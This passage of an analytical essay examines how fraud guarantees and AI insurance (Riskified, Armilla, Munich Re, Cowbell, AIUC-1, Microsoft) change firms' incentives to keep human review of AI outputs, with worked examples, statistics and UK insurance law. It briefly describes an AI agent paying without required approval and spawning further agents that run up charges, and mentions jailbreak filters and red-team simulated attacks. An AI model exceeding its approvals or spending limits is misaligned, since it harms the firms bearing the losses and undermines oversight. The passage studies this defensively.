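4. If a chargeback follows, the shop tells Riskified, typically within five days of learning about it. Riskified generally accepts claims for up to six months after it approved the order.
5. Riskified reimburses the shop for the lost sale, usually with a credit on future invoices. If a challenge to the chargeback succeeds, Riskified gets the money back.

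Once Riskified has approved an order, the shop gains nothing by checking it again. Suppose a shop sells a jacket for $150 that cost it $100. Without a guarantee, a fraudulent order costs the shop $100, so it may be worth paying somebody to spot the fraud. With the guarantee, Riskified credits the shop with $150, and the shop makes the same $50, before the fee, as it would on an honest sale. An employee who spots the fraud and cancels the order saves Riskified $150 and costs the shop $50. Full cover in the basic model only removed the financial reason to check, whereas this guarantee leaves the shop better off if nobody checks.

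Riskified advertises in *What is a chargeback guarantee?* that a guarantee lets a shop's fraud team work on more valuable projects than manually reviewing orders. Its *Protect profits and prevent chargebacks at scale* reports a 20% fall in manually reviewed orders at Rue Gilt Groupe, an online retailer. Riskified presumably chose a flattering example, and even there most of the manual review seems to have continued.

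Some of the fall in manual review would probably have happened without a guarantee. Bain finds that tools from vendors that only score each order for risk, and leave the shop to bear the chargebacks, also reduce manual review. Riskified sells some screening for a fixed fee without a guarantee. Comparing customers with and without a guarantee would show how much review the guarantee itself removes, provided the shops were otherwise similar.

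### Has the check moved or disappeared?

A shop that stops reviewing approved orders because someone else pays for the fraud fits the definition of moral hazard. But Riskified, unlike the car factory's insurer, can stop a bad order before it ships. It can also compare each order with transactions at hundreds of other merchants, which no single shop can do. The question is whether Riskified has enough reason to be careful.

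Riskified tracks its losses with a chargebacks-to-billings ratio, which is its chargeback expenses divided by the amounts it bills customers. Its accounts for 2025 show revenue of $344.6 million and a cost of revenue of $166.6 million, which includes chargebacks along with hosting, staff and other costs of providing the service. Chargebacks therefore took at most 48 cents of each dollar of revenue. Revenue differs a little from billings because Riskified counts part of each fee as revenue only once its risk on the order has ended.

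Riskified's cost of revenue has since risen as a share of revenue, from 51% in the second quarter of 2025 to 54% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the results it published in August (Riskified, 2026). The amount it had set aside for chargebacks rose from $10.5 million at the end of 2025 to $13.8 million at the end of June 2026. The World Cup and other sports events increased ticket sales that quarter, and Riskified classes tickets and travel as a riskier business, so these increases don't show that its customers had become careless.

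A vendor that spends around half its revenue on its own mistakes has a strong reason to avoid them. Riskified uses automatic alerts, and its analysts examine its overall exposure at least once a day. The human work has moved from the shop, where people reviewed individual outputs, to Riskified, where people mostly monitor the system and nobody needs to read every order.

Fraud screening also suits this arrangement because the vendor soon learns whether it was right. More than 90% of chargebacks arrive within 90 days of the transaction, and each one identifies an order the vendor was wrong to approve. Riskified retrains its models on these chargebacks, so its ordinary business gives it something close to a labelled sample. By contrast, a bank that overvalues a house may not find out for years.

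A shop that declines an order never learns whether the customer was honest. Bain points out that a guaranteed-payments vendor can approve some orders that its model scores as fraudulent, to find out whether they are. The vendor pays for the bad ones, and the shop gets sales it would otherwise have refused. If a vendor sold only risk scores, its customers would have to cover the losses from this kind of test.

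For stolen-card fraud, the specific loss that the vendor pays for, checking has mostly moved to the party best placed to do it.

That is a judgement about incentives, and the published results only weakly support it. Bain credits Signifyd with cutting retailers' fraud and chargeback costs by 55% to 95%, but a guarantee would lower a retailer's costs even if thieves stole just as much, because the vendor pays for the losses.

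### What the shop still controls

The guarantee covers fraud, but some chargebacks come from customers who are unhappy with a purchase and dispute the payment instead of returning the goods. Riskified sells separate tools to help shops contest chargebacks that Riskified isn't liable for and to detect abuse of refund policies. It mentions covering other kinds of chargeback as a newer line of business. Where the guarantee covers only fraud, a shop still pays when it sends the wrong jacket or loses the parcel, so it still has a reason to check its deliveries and refunds.

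The hazard is greater where the shop's carelessness leads to fraud that the vendor has to pay for. For example, a customer might phone after Riskified has approved an order and ask the shop to send it to a different address. A shop that bore the loss would question the request, but a guaranteed shop has little reason to unless its contract excludes altered orders from the guarantee. Poor security at the shop could also lead to such fraud by letting thieves into customers' accounts. Riskified lists large fraud attacks on merchants and security incidents among the things that can raise its chargeback ratio.

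Riskified also depends on data from the shop's ordering, payment, delivery and refund systems, and it warns investors that its models may become less accurate if those connections fail or the data become unavailable. A shop that bears no fraud losses has less reason to fix a broken connection quickly. Riskified can detect missing data more easily than careless packing, so this is probably one of the easier problems to police.

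A shop may also choose which orders to send. Riskified lets new customers start with only part of their business, and a shop could hold back its loyal customers' orders and submit the doubtful ones. Riskified considers the share of orders submitted when it sets the fee, but it does this at the start of the contract, so a shop that becomes careless later doesn't immediately pay more. Riskified can respond sooner by approving fewer of that shop's orders, down to the minimum it has promised.

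### Honest customers who are refused

Making the vendor pay for fraud can hurt honest customers, because it gives the vendor a reason to be more suspicious than the shop would be. Riskified's revenue in 2025 was about 22 cents for every $100 of orders it reviewed. At that rate, it earns 33 cents on the $150 jacket, but it pays $150 if it approves a fraudulent order. Taken alone, an order loses Riskified money on average if the chance of fraud is above about 0.22%. A shop bearing its own losses makes $50 on an honest order and loses $100 on a fraudulent one, so it would accept any chance of fraud below one in three.

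Actual fees vary with risk, but the gap is so large that a fee on approved orders can't close it alone. Riskified presents that fee as a disincentive to declining too many orders, but the minimum approval rate must close most of the gap. Riskified says its promised rates are typically higher than its customers achieved on their own. It deducts adjustments for these promises from its revenue, which suggests that it loses money when it misses one.

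Without such a minimum, a guarantee can reward the wrong behavior. Munich Re gives the example of a vendor that guarantees its fraud model will catch every fraudulent transaction, with a payout for each one it misses. The vendor could meet that guarantee with a model that declines every order.

Even with a minimum approval rate, the vendor chooses which customers to refuse. If it promises to approve 98% of orders by value, it can decline $2 million out of every $100 million, and it owes nothing to the honest customers it turns away. The shop also loses later sales, since 39% of shoppers don't return to a retailer after a declined payment, according to Bain. It may not notice these losses, because customers who go elsewhere rarely explain why.

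Human reviewers and older systems refuse honest customers too. Bain reports that when the US retailer Hot Topic hired Signifyd, the vendor approved 94% of the orders that the retailer would previously have declined. If most of those orders were genuine, the guarantee greatly reduced wrongful refusals. Bain does not say how many were fraudulent, though Signifyd would have had to pay for them.

The shop can also keep some review for itself. Riskified lets merchants examine the orders it has declined and accept them anyway, without the guarantee. Suppose a shop reviews 100 declined orders of $150 each, 20 of them honest, and earns $1,000 because its reviewer accepts all 20. If the reviews cost $3 each and the reviewer also accepts 5% of the 80 fraudulent orders, the shop spends $300 on reviewing and loses $400 on fraud, which leaves it $300 better off. If the reviewer accepts 10% of the fraudulent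 orders, the shop loses $100 overall.

A shop with a guarantee should therefore stop reviewing approved orders, but it may benefit from reviewing declined ones if its staff are good at it. A shop that has dismissed all its reviewers can't review declined orders, and it will have trouble telling how many honest customers its vendor turns away.

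## How the payout trigger affects checking

Chargebacks are an unusually clear trigger because each one identifies the order that Riskified must pay for. A chatbot's wrong answer to a customer usually produces no such notice, and insurers have chosen different events to pay on. Some pay for a single harmful error. Others pay only if the AI's accuracy falls below a measured baseline, or if the year's losses exceed an agreed total. The trigger determines which errors the deployer still pays for, and therefore which checks are worth paying for.

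### A single harmful error

A guarantee to catch every fraudulent transaction works this way. The podcast Data Science Conversations, which interviewed Munich Re, mentions a similar promise of 100% accuracy for AI that detects faults in solar panels, and one of 99.9% for card fraud. The 99.9% promise leaves the customer to bear about one miss in every thousand cases.

A deployer with single-error cover still pays the deductible, any loss above the policy limit, and the cost of errors it never notices. A deductible on each error preserves the checks on small mistakes but not on large ones. If the deductible is $1,000 and a chatbot's mistakes cost $50 each, the firm bears the full loss and has as much reason to review the answers as it had without cover. Suppose instead that an AI pays suppliers and makes a $20,000 mistake in one of every 10,000 payments. A $0.50 human review that catches 80%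 of these mistakes prevents $1.60 of expected loss per payment. But the firm bears only $1,000 of each mistake, so the review saves it only $0.08, and it stops reviewing payments.

A firm insured against its own losses still has reason to look for errors afterwards, because it can't claim for an error it hasn't found. Liability cover gives it less reason to look, because the insurer pays when somebody makes a claim, and a customer who hasn't noticed the mistake won't make one.

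The mortgage cover that Munich Re advertises excludes mistakes that a human valuer would also have made. To claim, the bank presumably needs a valuer to estimate what the house was worth on the day of the loan. This keeps some human valuation going, but only for loans that have already gone wrong.

### A fall below a measured baseline

The liability policy that Armilla launched in 2025 paid out only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed below initial expectations, so one mistake was not enough. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), which reproduces a Financial Times article, gives the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Armilla said the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had done worse than expected. The policy might not have covered the loss if the chatbot had always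 been wrong about bereavement fares but right about nearly everything else.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year and each wrong one costs $50. At 95% accuracy, the firm bears $250,000 of losses, and the policy pays nothing. At 85%, losses are $750,000. Armilla's illustration leaves open whether the policy would pay for all 15 wrong answers in every hundred or only for the extra ten, and how far accuracy must fall before the policy pays. Jascha Prosiegel, an underwriter at Munich Re, describes the insured risk as "errors above expectation" (Prosiegel, in *Insuring AI*), which suggests the policy would pay only for the extra ten.

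If the cover pays only after a large fall in accuracy, the firm keeps its full incentive to review the AI's work in an ordinary year, because it bears the whole cost of ordinary errors. After a large fall, it has much less reason to add reviewers or repair the system. A firm without cover would review more at that point, since review is worth most when the AI is making the most mistakes.

The payout formula can also give a firm near the threshold a reason to let accuracy fall. If the insurer paid for every error once accuracy fell below 92%, a firm at 92.1% would be better off just below the threshold. Michael Berger of Munich Re told Emerj, an AI research company, that Munich Re ties the payout to the size of the shortfall, which discourages clients from exaggerating a failure. A firm just below the threshold therefore receives very little.

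Payouts may also be too small to affect checking. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) describes an Armilla guarantee whose limit was the annual cost of the AI model, for a premium of 3% to 5% of that cost. A firm that paid $20,000 a year for a chatbot could recover at most $20,000, while a fall from 95% to 85% would cost it $500,000 in the example above. The firm would also have had to notify the vendor and allow time for a repair before it could recover anything. It would be a mistake for a firm to rely on such a guarantee to replace its reviewers.

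Armilla's cover has since become broader. In January 2026, it announced that its liability policy would cover other people's losses from hallucination, inaccuracies, drift or "measurable underperformance" (Armilla, 2026). Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives the example of a retailer whose chatbot quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist, and mentions no baseline. In another, an AI agent falls below an accuracy figure listed in the policy and then places orders with the wrong suppliers. Armilla may therefore now pay for some single errors, but only the policy wording could confirm this. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats. They relied mostly on public descriptions, and warn that these show what insurers say they cover, not what they would pay.

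### Total losses above a threshold

Munich Re's description of AI insurance differs from Armilla's 2025 illustration. Munich Re says the cover suits frequent, small losses that add up to a significant sum, and protects firms against "excessive losses". This description fits a trigger based on total losses, though Munich Re offers several kinds and doesn't publish their thresholds.

With a total-loss trigger, the deployer pays for every error until its losses reach the threshold, and for none after that. In the earlier worked example, the firm's AI gets 2% of 100,000 answers wrong, and each error costs $50. Without review, the firm loses $100,000 a year. With review, it loses $20,000 and pays its reviewers $50,000, a total of $70,000. If the threshold is $80,000, the firm keeps reviewing, because stopping would cost it $10,000 more. If the threshold is $60,000, it stops reviewing and saves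 $10,000, while the insurer pays out $40,000. Munich Re advertises its "low coverage thresholds", which make the cover more useful to buyers but reduce the benefit they get from checking.

The incentive also changes during the year. Suppose the threshold is $80,000 and a single incident in March costs the firm that much. Review no longer saves the firm anything, so it can dismiss its reviewers until the policy renews. Over the remaining 75,000 answers, it saves $37,500 in pay and the insurer bears an extra $60,000 in losses. The insurer could prevent this by making the firm keep paying a share of each loss above the threshold. On these figures, the share would have to be at least 62.5%, which is a heavy burden for a firm that has just had a large loss.

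Under this trigger, only checks that keep a normal year's losses below the threshold remain worthwhile. Checks against a catastrophe lose their value, although a firm may still want them to protect its customers or reputation.

### Raw and delivered accuracy

People may check and correct an AI's answers before anyone relies on them. *Raw accuracy* is the share of answers that are right before this review, and *delivered accuracy* is the share that are right when they reach the customer. A policy with an accuracy trigger has to specify which one it uses, and the choice can determine whether the insurer pays for errors that get through when a business drops its reviewers.

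Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and reviewers correct half of its errors, so 95% of the answers customers receive are correct. If the firm stops reviewing, that falls to 90%. A policy that pays when the accuracy of delivered answers falls below 92% would now pay, even though the model hasn't changed. A policy that pays when accuracy before review falls below 87% would pay nothing, because that accuracy is still 90%.

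Whether the firm gains from stopping depends on how much the policy pays. With 100,000 answers, $50 per error and $0.50 per review, and leaving out the premium, the costs are:

| What the firm does | What the policy pays for | Insurer pays | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every answer | Nothing, since no threshold is crossed | $0 | $300,000 |
| Stops reviewing | Nothing, since raw accuracy is unchanged | $0 | $500,000 |
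| Stops reviewing | Delivered errors beyond 8% | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Stops reviewing | Delivered errors beyond the usual 5% | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Stops reviewing | Every delivered error | $500,000 | $0 |

A payout trigger based on delivered accuracy therefore doesn't always lead a firm to stop reviewing. If the insurer pays only for errors beyond the 8% that the threshold allows, the gap between 95% and 92% works like a deductible. A firm that stops reviewing bears three extra errors in every hundred answers, which cost it $1.50 per answer, while a review costs $0.50. It would stop reviewing if the threshold were above 94%. If the insurer covers the whole shortfall from the original 95%, stopping is profitable.

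Another weakness of a delivered baseline is that the firm controls part of what the insurer measures. A firm could assign its best reviewers while the insurer measures the baseline and then reduce their number, which would make a later payout more likely.

Measuring raw accuracy removes these problems while the AI works normally, but they can return when it fails. If raw accuracy falls to 80% and the policy reimburses the firm's actual losses, each error that a reviewer catches saves the insurer money, so the firm has little reason to pay the reviewer. An insurer could instead pay a fixed $50,000 for each percentage point below 87%, or $350,000 here, regardless of how many errors reached customers. The firm would then keep all the savings from its reviewing. Insurance that pays a set amount when a measurement crosses a threshold is called *parametric*, and Mixides describes the structure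 of aiSure as "parametric-like". However, Munich Re's white paper *Insuring Generative AI* describes a policy that requires both damage and measured underperformance and then covers "the damage incurred", which sounds like reimbursement.

Published descriptions mostly suggest that payouts depend on the AI's raw accuracy. Munich Re's *Case Study* on MKIII, a company whose AI predicts loan defaults for credit unions, says the insurance covers losses from inaccurate predictions. It doesn't mention loan officers' decisions. The 2024 term sheet for Armilla's guarantee excludes faults caused by processing steps that come after the AI and fall outside the vendor's agreement. A deployer's own reviewers would probably count as such a step, so dropping them would not in itself trigger a payout.

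A policy can also pay for human checking. Berger told Emerj about a vendor whose AI finds harmful posts on social media and ranks them for human moderators. If the AI performs badly, the platform needs more moderators or longer shifts, and the guarantee compensates it for the cost.

### Proving that accuracy fell

Any accuracy trigger requires somebody to know which outputs were right, and in some uses later events show this. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram of Mosaic gave examples of thresholds his firm might write into a policy, such as valuing homes to within 10% of the eventual sale price or catching 98% of fraudulent transactions. Mosaic checks the predictions against real outcomes and requires past data of this kind before it offers cover. A lender eventually learns the sale price of many homes whether or not it employs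 reviewers.

A firm doesn't automatically learn whether an AI answered a customer's question about returns correctly. Someone has to check a sample of answers and label each one right or wrong, so a firm that has stopped checking may be unable to prove its loss. Complaints are a poor substitute because they mostly involve errors and don't show how many answers were correct.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for the number of labelled outputs needed:

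N = [(z₁√(p₀(1-p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1-p₁))) / (p₁-p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the baseline error rate and p₁ is the higher error rate that the firm wants to detect. For a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise in errors, z₁ is 1.645 if the firm accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in accuracy (the test's *power*), z₂ is 0.842. For a fall from 95% to 85%, the error rates are 0.05 and 0.15, and

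N = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.10]² ≈ 44.

For a fall from 95% to 93%, a fifth as large, the same calculation gives about 820 answers, nearly 19 times as many.

The formula approximates the exact binomial distribution with a normal one. NIST advises using it only when the sample would contain at least five errors at the baseline rate, and 44 answers at a 5% error rate would contain 2.2 on average. An exact calculation gives 52 answers instead of 44, and NIST's suggested correction, which adds 1/(p₁-p₀), gives 54. The same correction raises 820 to about 870. The formula also assumes that the baseline is known exactly. If the insurer measured the baseline on a separate sample, each of the two samples would need about 110 answers for the larger fall and 1,740 for the smaller one.

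Showing that accuracy is below a threshold takes more evidence than showing that it has changed from the baseline. In the example with reviewers, customers receive 90% correct answers and the policy pays below 92%. The firm needs about 1,220 labelled answers to show, to the same standard, that accuracy is below 92%. A contract could skip the statistical test and compare the sample's accuracy with 92%, but chance would then decide many claims. An AI with a true accuracy of 93% would score below 92% in about a quarter of samples of 200 answers.

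Labelling on this scale is still cheap for a large firm. At $5 for a careful label, 1,220 answers cost $6,100, against a payout of $100,000. A business whose chatbot handles 100 questions a month would need about a year to collect that many, so it could prove little except a collapse in accuracy. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a firm tests a fresh sample every month and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Insurers may therefore want stricter tests, which need larger samples.

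The need for proof gives an insured firm a reason to keep monitoring, but little reason to review answers before they go out. A firm can label a few hundred answers a year for its insurer and send the other 99,000 unread.

The firm must also keep records. If it saved its chatbot's answers, it can label them right or wrong later, but it may not be able to tell whether a price quoted last March was correct at the time. In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim requires a record of the AI system's state at the time of the loss as well as evidence of the loss itself. That record includes the prompt, the documents the AI retrieved, the model version and any approvals. Human review often produces some of these records, so a firm that drops it has to collect them another way.

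### When the baseline no longer fits

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 97% of questions about deliveries correctly and 77% of questions about returns. When the insurer measures the baseline, 90% of the questions are about deliveries, so overall accuracy is 95%. After the shop sells a bad batch of shoes, 60% of the questions are about returns, and overall accuracy falls to 85%. This matches the fall in Armilla's illustration, even though the chatbot answers each kind of question as accurately as before.

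Prosiegel distinguishes *covariate shift*, a change in the inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in the right answer to the same input. If a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, its chatbot's old answer becomes wrong. Data Science Conversations mentions AI systems that lost more than $300 million because they failed to adjust their house valuations when prices fell. After either kind of change, the baseline describes conditions that no longer exist, and a fresh test on the original questions would miss a covariate shift.

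Insurers treat these changes differently. Armilla's 2025 liability policy covers losses caused by drift, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and one of Armilla's current examples is a loan model that fails after its input data change. By contrast, the 2024 term sheet excludes use with data that are incomplete or misleading compared with what Armilla tested. An insurer could argue that this exclusion applies to a surge in questions about returns, though the wording is unclear.

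The deployer is most likely to notice these changes, because it knows when its customers ask new questions or its own rules change. A model update is harder for it to see. Many chatbots run on a large general model that another company maintains, and according to Munich Re's white paper, users of such applications often can't tell when or how that company updates the model. A vendor that only builds on the model may not know either. The term sheet also excludes changes by the vendor that affect performance, so the buyer of that guarantee would have borne the cost of a bad update it couldn't prevent.

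Munich Re deals with updates by requiring closer monitoring from the vendor and reserving a right to change the cover. It may pause the guarantee when it expects or detects a significant decline in the underlying model, and it may also adjust the threshold or charge more. Suppose an update lowers a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 91%, and the insurer lowers the threshold from 92% to 88%. The policy pays nothing, and the deployer bears the cost of four more errors in every hundred answers, or $200,000 a year in the running example. The deployer then has a strong reason to bring its reviewers back, but only if somebody tells it about the new threshold or it finds the fall in accuracy in its own labelled sample.

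## Policy conditions that require people to check

An insurer that wants firms to check more than an accuracy trigger encourages can make checking a policy condition and refuse to pay a firm that stops.

In the earlier worked example, a firm with 60% cover gained $18,000 a year by ending human review, and its insurer then paid $60,000 of its losses. If the firm would lose that $60,000 once the insurer found out, ending review is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 30%. The insurer can therefore deter the firm without catching every breach, as long as the firm believes that somebody might look. Insurers probably look hardest after a large claim. An insurer will want to know who approved an agent's $20,000 payment to the wrong supplier, but it won't investigate a $50 refund.

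Before the policy starts, an insurer can question the firm, test its AI and record what the firm will use it for. During the policy, it can require the firm to have people approve certain actions, monitor the system, keep records and report changes to the model. The contract must also specify what the insurer may do if the firm doesn't meet these requirements. Armilla, Cowbell and AIUC, a startup that insures AI agents, have described their products in public, but none appears to have published a full policy wording.

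### Questions and tests before cover

Armilla tests a client's model and assesses whether the client's risk management follows international standards, according to Newsmax. Writing on Armilla's behalf, Dawson and Wahl (2026) say in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that its underwriters use evidence from outside assessors, including evidence of alignment with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. But this evidence describes the client as it was when it bought the policy. Dawson and Wahl don't mention a duty to keep reviewing outputs afterwards, though Armilla's contracts may contain one.

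Insurers of professional firms are starting to ask about human review, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan's summary of a report on professional liability cover by the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for underwriters at Lloyd's. The insurers' questionnaires cover acceptable-use policies, staff training and "human-in-the-loop protocols", which are rules about when a person must check or approve what an AI produces. Firms with strong controls are likely to get better prices and terms.

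Other insurers ask for much less. Testudo, which sells liability cover for generative AI, can quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors" about the model's provider, the application and the business, its representative Lewin-Smith told S&P Global. That is probably too little time to find out whether anyone at the business reads its chatbot's answers.

A written record of permitted use makes a later breach easier to prove. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) lists evidence that firms could keep on their high-risk uses of AI, including an "approved operating envelope", model versions, permissions and "human-approval points". An insurer could attach such a record to a policy. If the record allows an agent to refund up to £200 on its own and requires an employee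 to approve anything larger, an unapproved refund of £5,000 is clearly a breach. The policy could also require the firm to notify the insurer before it replaces a listed model.

### What AIUC-1 requires of people

AIUC sells insurance alongside its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Independent auditors try to make an agent hallucinate, leak data or act dangerously, and the insurance price reflects how safe the agent is (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became eligible for insurance through AIUC-1 certification, which requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks (AiNews).

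Those simulations test the AI, but AIUC-1 also sets requirements for people. Schellman, an audit firm, says the standard's assessment includes human review of flagged harmful outputs and formal approval processes. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a firm must document which changes to its system need formal review or approval, make a named person accountable for each, and keep evidence of the approval. It also needs a plan for hallucinated outputs that cost customers substantial sums.

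The requirement on human review is looser than these summaries suggest. myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs* gives the text of requirement C007 as "Implement an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review". The page lists C007 as optional, with a frequency of every 12 months, so a firm could apparently earn the certificate without meeting it. Typical evidence includes a document that defines which outputs are high-risk, for instance by setting a threshold for financial advice. An auditor would also need records of the reviews to find out whether anybody reads the flagged outputs.

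A vendor's certificate also gives an insurer little information about the vendor's customers. If a dental clinic uses a certified voice agent to book appointments, the simulations won't show whether anyone at the clinic listens to the calls.

### Cover that pays when approval is missing

Under Cowbell's policy, a missing approval is grounds for paying a claim rather than refusing one. The policy's definition of an AI Incident includes an AI tool that "acts without required approval" or "fails to operate within established controls", according to Insurance Journal. Suppose a firm requires a manager to approve payments above $5,000, and its AI agent sends $20,000 without that approval. Cowbell's description suggests that the policy would cover whatever money the firm can't recover.

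Insurance may even cover costs that result from a firm's own lax controls. Cowbell's announced cover includes AI usage charges that build up after "failures to enforce spending limits". In one of its examples, reported by Bacudo, an AI quoting agent keeps launching more agents, and weak spending controls let the charges mount until the business suspends the quoting agent.

The required approvals are presumably those the firm has chosen for itself. A firm without any approval rule couldn't claim under that heading, but it might claim for "inaccurate or unsafe outputs". The trigger therefore gives firms little reason to introduce approvals, and Cowbell has to encourage approvals through its prices and its choice of clients.

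Cowbell proposes "continuous telemetry", an automatic feed of data about how a client monitors and controls its AI. Bacudo reports that clients can connect tools such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. This data might show that an agent sends payments without an approval step, but not how carefully anyone reads the invoices. The full policy may also contain conditions that the announcement leaves out.

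No insurer seems to have published an endorsement (an amendment to a policy) that makes a professional firm's cover depend on human review of AI output. Francis-Pike and colleagues report that some new products restore AI cover "under specific, well-defined conditions", but they don't quote any. In its guide *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, Chubb, a large insurer, suggests that buyers of cover against payment fraud ask which controls the underwriter expects, such as calling the supplier back or having two people approve a payment, and whether these will be strict conditions of cover. An accountancy firm that uses AI to draft tax advice could ask the same about its partners' review.

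### Microsoft's published conditions

Microsoft publishes the conditions of its Customer Copyright Commitment. If somebody sues a customer for copyright infringement over the output of certain Microsoft AI products, Microsoft will defend the customer and pay any adverse judgment. The commitment covers intellectual property claims, not wrong answers, so it would not have covered Air Canada's mistake about bereavement fares.

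Many customers build their own products on Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft provides OpenAI's models, and can configure the safety settings. To keep the commitment, Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires them to have:

- a standing instruction to the model (a "metaprompt") to avoid copyright infringement;
- for open-ended text generation, a filter that blocks protected text and another that blocks jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its rules;
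- for code generation, the jailbreak filter and one that either blocks protected code or labels it, in which case the customer must comply with any licence cited for the disputed code;
- results from the customer's own tests for third-party content, with a remedy for any significant, continuing copying, in a report that it keeps and hands over if it makes a claim.

A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must show that it met Microsoft's requirements. When Microsoft adds a requirement for existing products, customers get six months to meet it. These requirements don't apply to Copilot products whose safety settings cannot be changed.

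Most of the conditions are easy to verify because they concern settings. A filter was either on or off when the disputed text came out, and the customer's records may show which. Some customers use an asynchronous filter, which checks text after it comes out, and Microsoft doesn't cover text that this filter flags. A customer may choose this filter for speed, but then bears the loss from text that a blocking filter would have stopped.

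The testing condition is less exact. Microsoft accepts red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output), systematic measurement or something equivalent, and doesn't specify a sample size or how often to repeat the tests. A customer might test once, rebuild its product a year later and still present the original report. Nothing on the list requires a person to review outputs before they go out.

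An insurer could write similarly checkable conditions for wrong answers. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), tells organisations to document their sampling method and size, their target accuracy rates and how far results may fall short. It also tells them to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. On this basis, an insurer could require a policyholder to label 50 randomly chosen answers each working day and keep the results, which anyone could later count.

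### Why vague duties do little

Many oversight duties are much less specific. Cohere, an AI developer, requires "appropriate human oversight" for some uses of its models but doesn't define it, as ConductAtlas points out. Under Anthropic's more precise policy for certain high-risk uses, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision" before release. A customer's payout doesn't depend on either term. The insurer Chubb expects disputes over whether a firm's monitoring for drift was "reasonable".

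English courts have for decades interpreted insurance conditions that require reasonable precautions. In *Fraser v Furman* (1967), an employer was liable for negligence after a worker trapped her hand in a welding machine. The employer's brokers had failed to arrange insurance, so the employer sued them for what an insurer would have paid. Any policy would have required the employer to "take reasonable precautions to prevent accident and disease". The brokers argued that the employer had breached this condition, but they lost in the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Diplock reasoned that employers buy such a policy largely to cover their own negligence, so the condition couldn't remove that cover. To rely on it, an insurer would have to show that the employer recognised a danger and did not care whether it was averted.

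In the High Court's *Tate Gallery (Board of Trustees of) v Duffy Construction Ltd & Anor* (2007), Mr Justice Jackson reviewed this and similar cases. He concluded that an insured business breaches a conventional "reasonable precautions" clause only if it is reckless, and that recklessness by its employees alone is not enough. In one of the cases, a haulage firm made hardly any enquiries before hiring a driver, who disappeared on his first day with a lorryload of bacon. The insurer still had to pay. According to Fenchurch Law's *Reasonable precautions conditions*, professional indemnity policies almost always contain such a clause, and courts read it in the same way.

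Insurers sometimes win. Browne Jacobson describes an Australian case in which the insured, Dhillon, knew how close the power lines were, recognised the danger and was indifferent to preventing it.

Suppose an AI policy requires the deployer to "take reasonable care to supervise its AI", and a manager ends all review because the chatbot has seemed reliable. This may be negligent, but under *Fraser v Furman* the insurer would probably have to pay. It could refuse if the people running the firm knew that the chatbot was giving harmful answers and didn't care. Diplock also said that the insured need not guard against dangers it doesn't foresee. A firm that has stopped reviewing answers is less likely to discover dangers, so a vague condition is easier to satisfy for a firm that checks less.

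Jackson added that a sufficiently clear clause could be stricter. For example, a duty to label 50 answers a day leaves a court much less to interpret.

### What the Insurance Act 2015 changed

Even when a firm has broken a precise condition, the insurer's remedy depends on the type of condition. If it is a mere condition, the insurer must pay the claim and can only seek damages for the breach. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this remedy of little use because the breach rarely causes the insurer a significant loss. If it is a *condition precedent*, which the insured must meet before the insurer owes anything, the insurer can decline the claim. Breaching the strictest kind of condition used to release the insurer from all liability under the policy.

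Section 10 of the UK Parliament's *Insurance Act 2015* (2015) abolished the rule that released an insurer from liability once the insured breached a strict condition. The change applies to contracts made after 12 August 2016, according to the barristers' chambers 7KBW (2017). A breach now suspends the cover until the insured puts it right. The insurer owes nothing for losses that occur during the suspension, or that result from something that happens during it.

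Section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* further limits when an insurer can refuse a claim. It covers terms that tend to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer can't rely on a breach of such a term if the insured shows that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". In an example from the Act's official notes, the insurer should pay for a flood even though the building's owner had fitted the wrong window locks. Section 11 can also apply to conditions precedent and exclusions, but not to terms that define the risk as a whole, such as a ban on using a vehicle commercially.

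Insurers can write stricter terms for business customers, but they must make the effect of those terms clear and unambiguous and take sufficient steps to draw the customer's attention to them before the contract begins. The Act covers only insurance contracts, and a vendor's promise such as Microsoft's is probably not one, so a customer that had switched off a required filter couldn't rely on section 11 to argue that the filter would have made no difference.

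Insurance contracts in the United States mostly fall under state law, and policyholders usually rely on how courts read the policy for protection. Courts generally interpret coverage broadly and exclusions narrowly, and some have held that exclusions should not remove a policy's fundamental protections, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. An American firm that missed its sample checks might therefore argue that the policy didn't clearly require them. A British firm could instead admit the breach and argue under section 11 that the breach had nothing to do with the loss.

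### A firm that stops sampling

Suppose a British retailer's policy contains a strict condition that an employee will label 50 randomly chosen chatbot answers every working day. The policy covers claims from customers who lose money by relying on wrong answers, and the insurer hasn't contracted out of the Act. The retailer stops labelling on 1 March and starts again on 1 June.

| Wrong answer given | Customer's loss | Can the insurer refuse under section 10? |
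|---|---|---|
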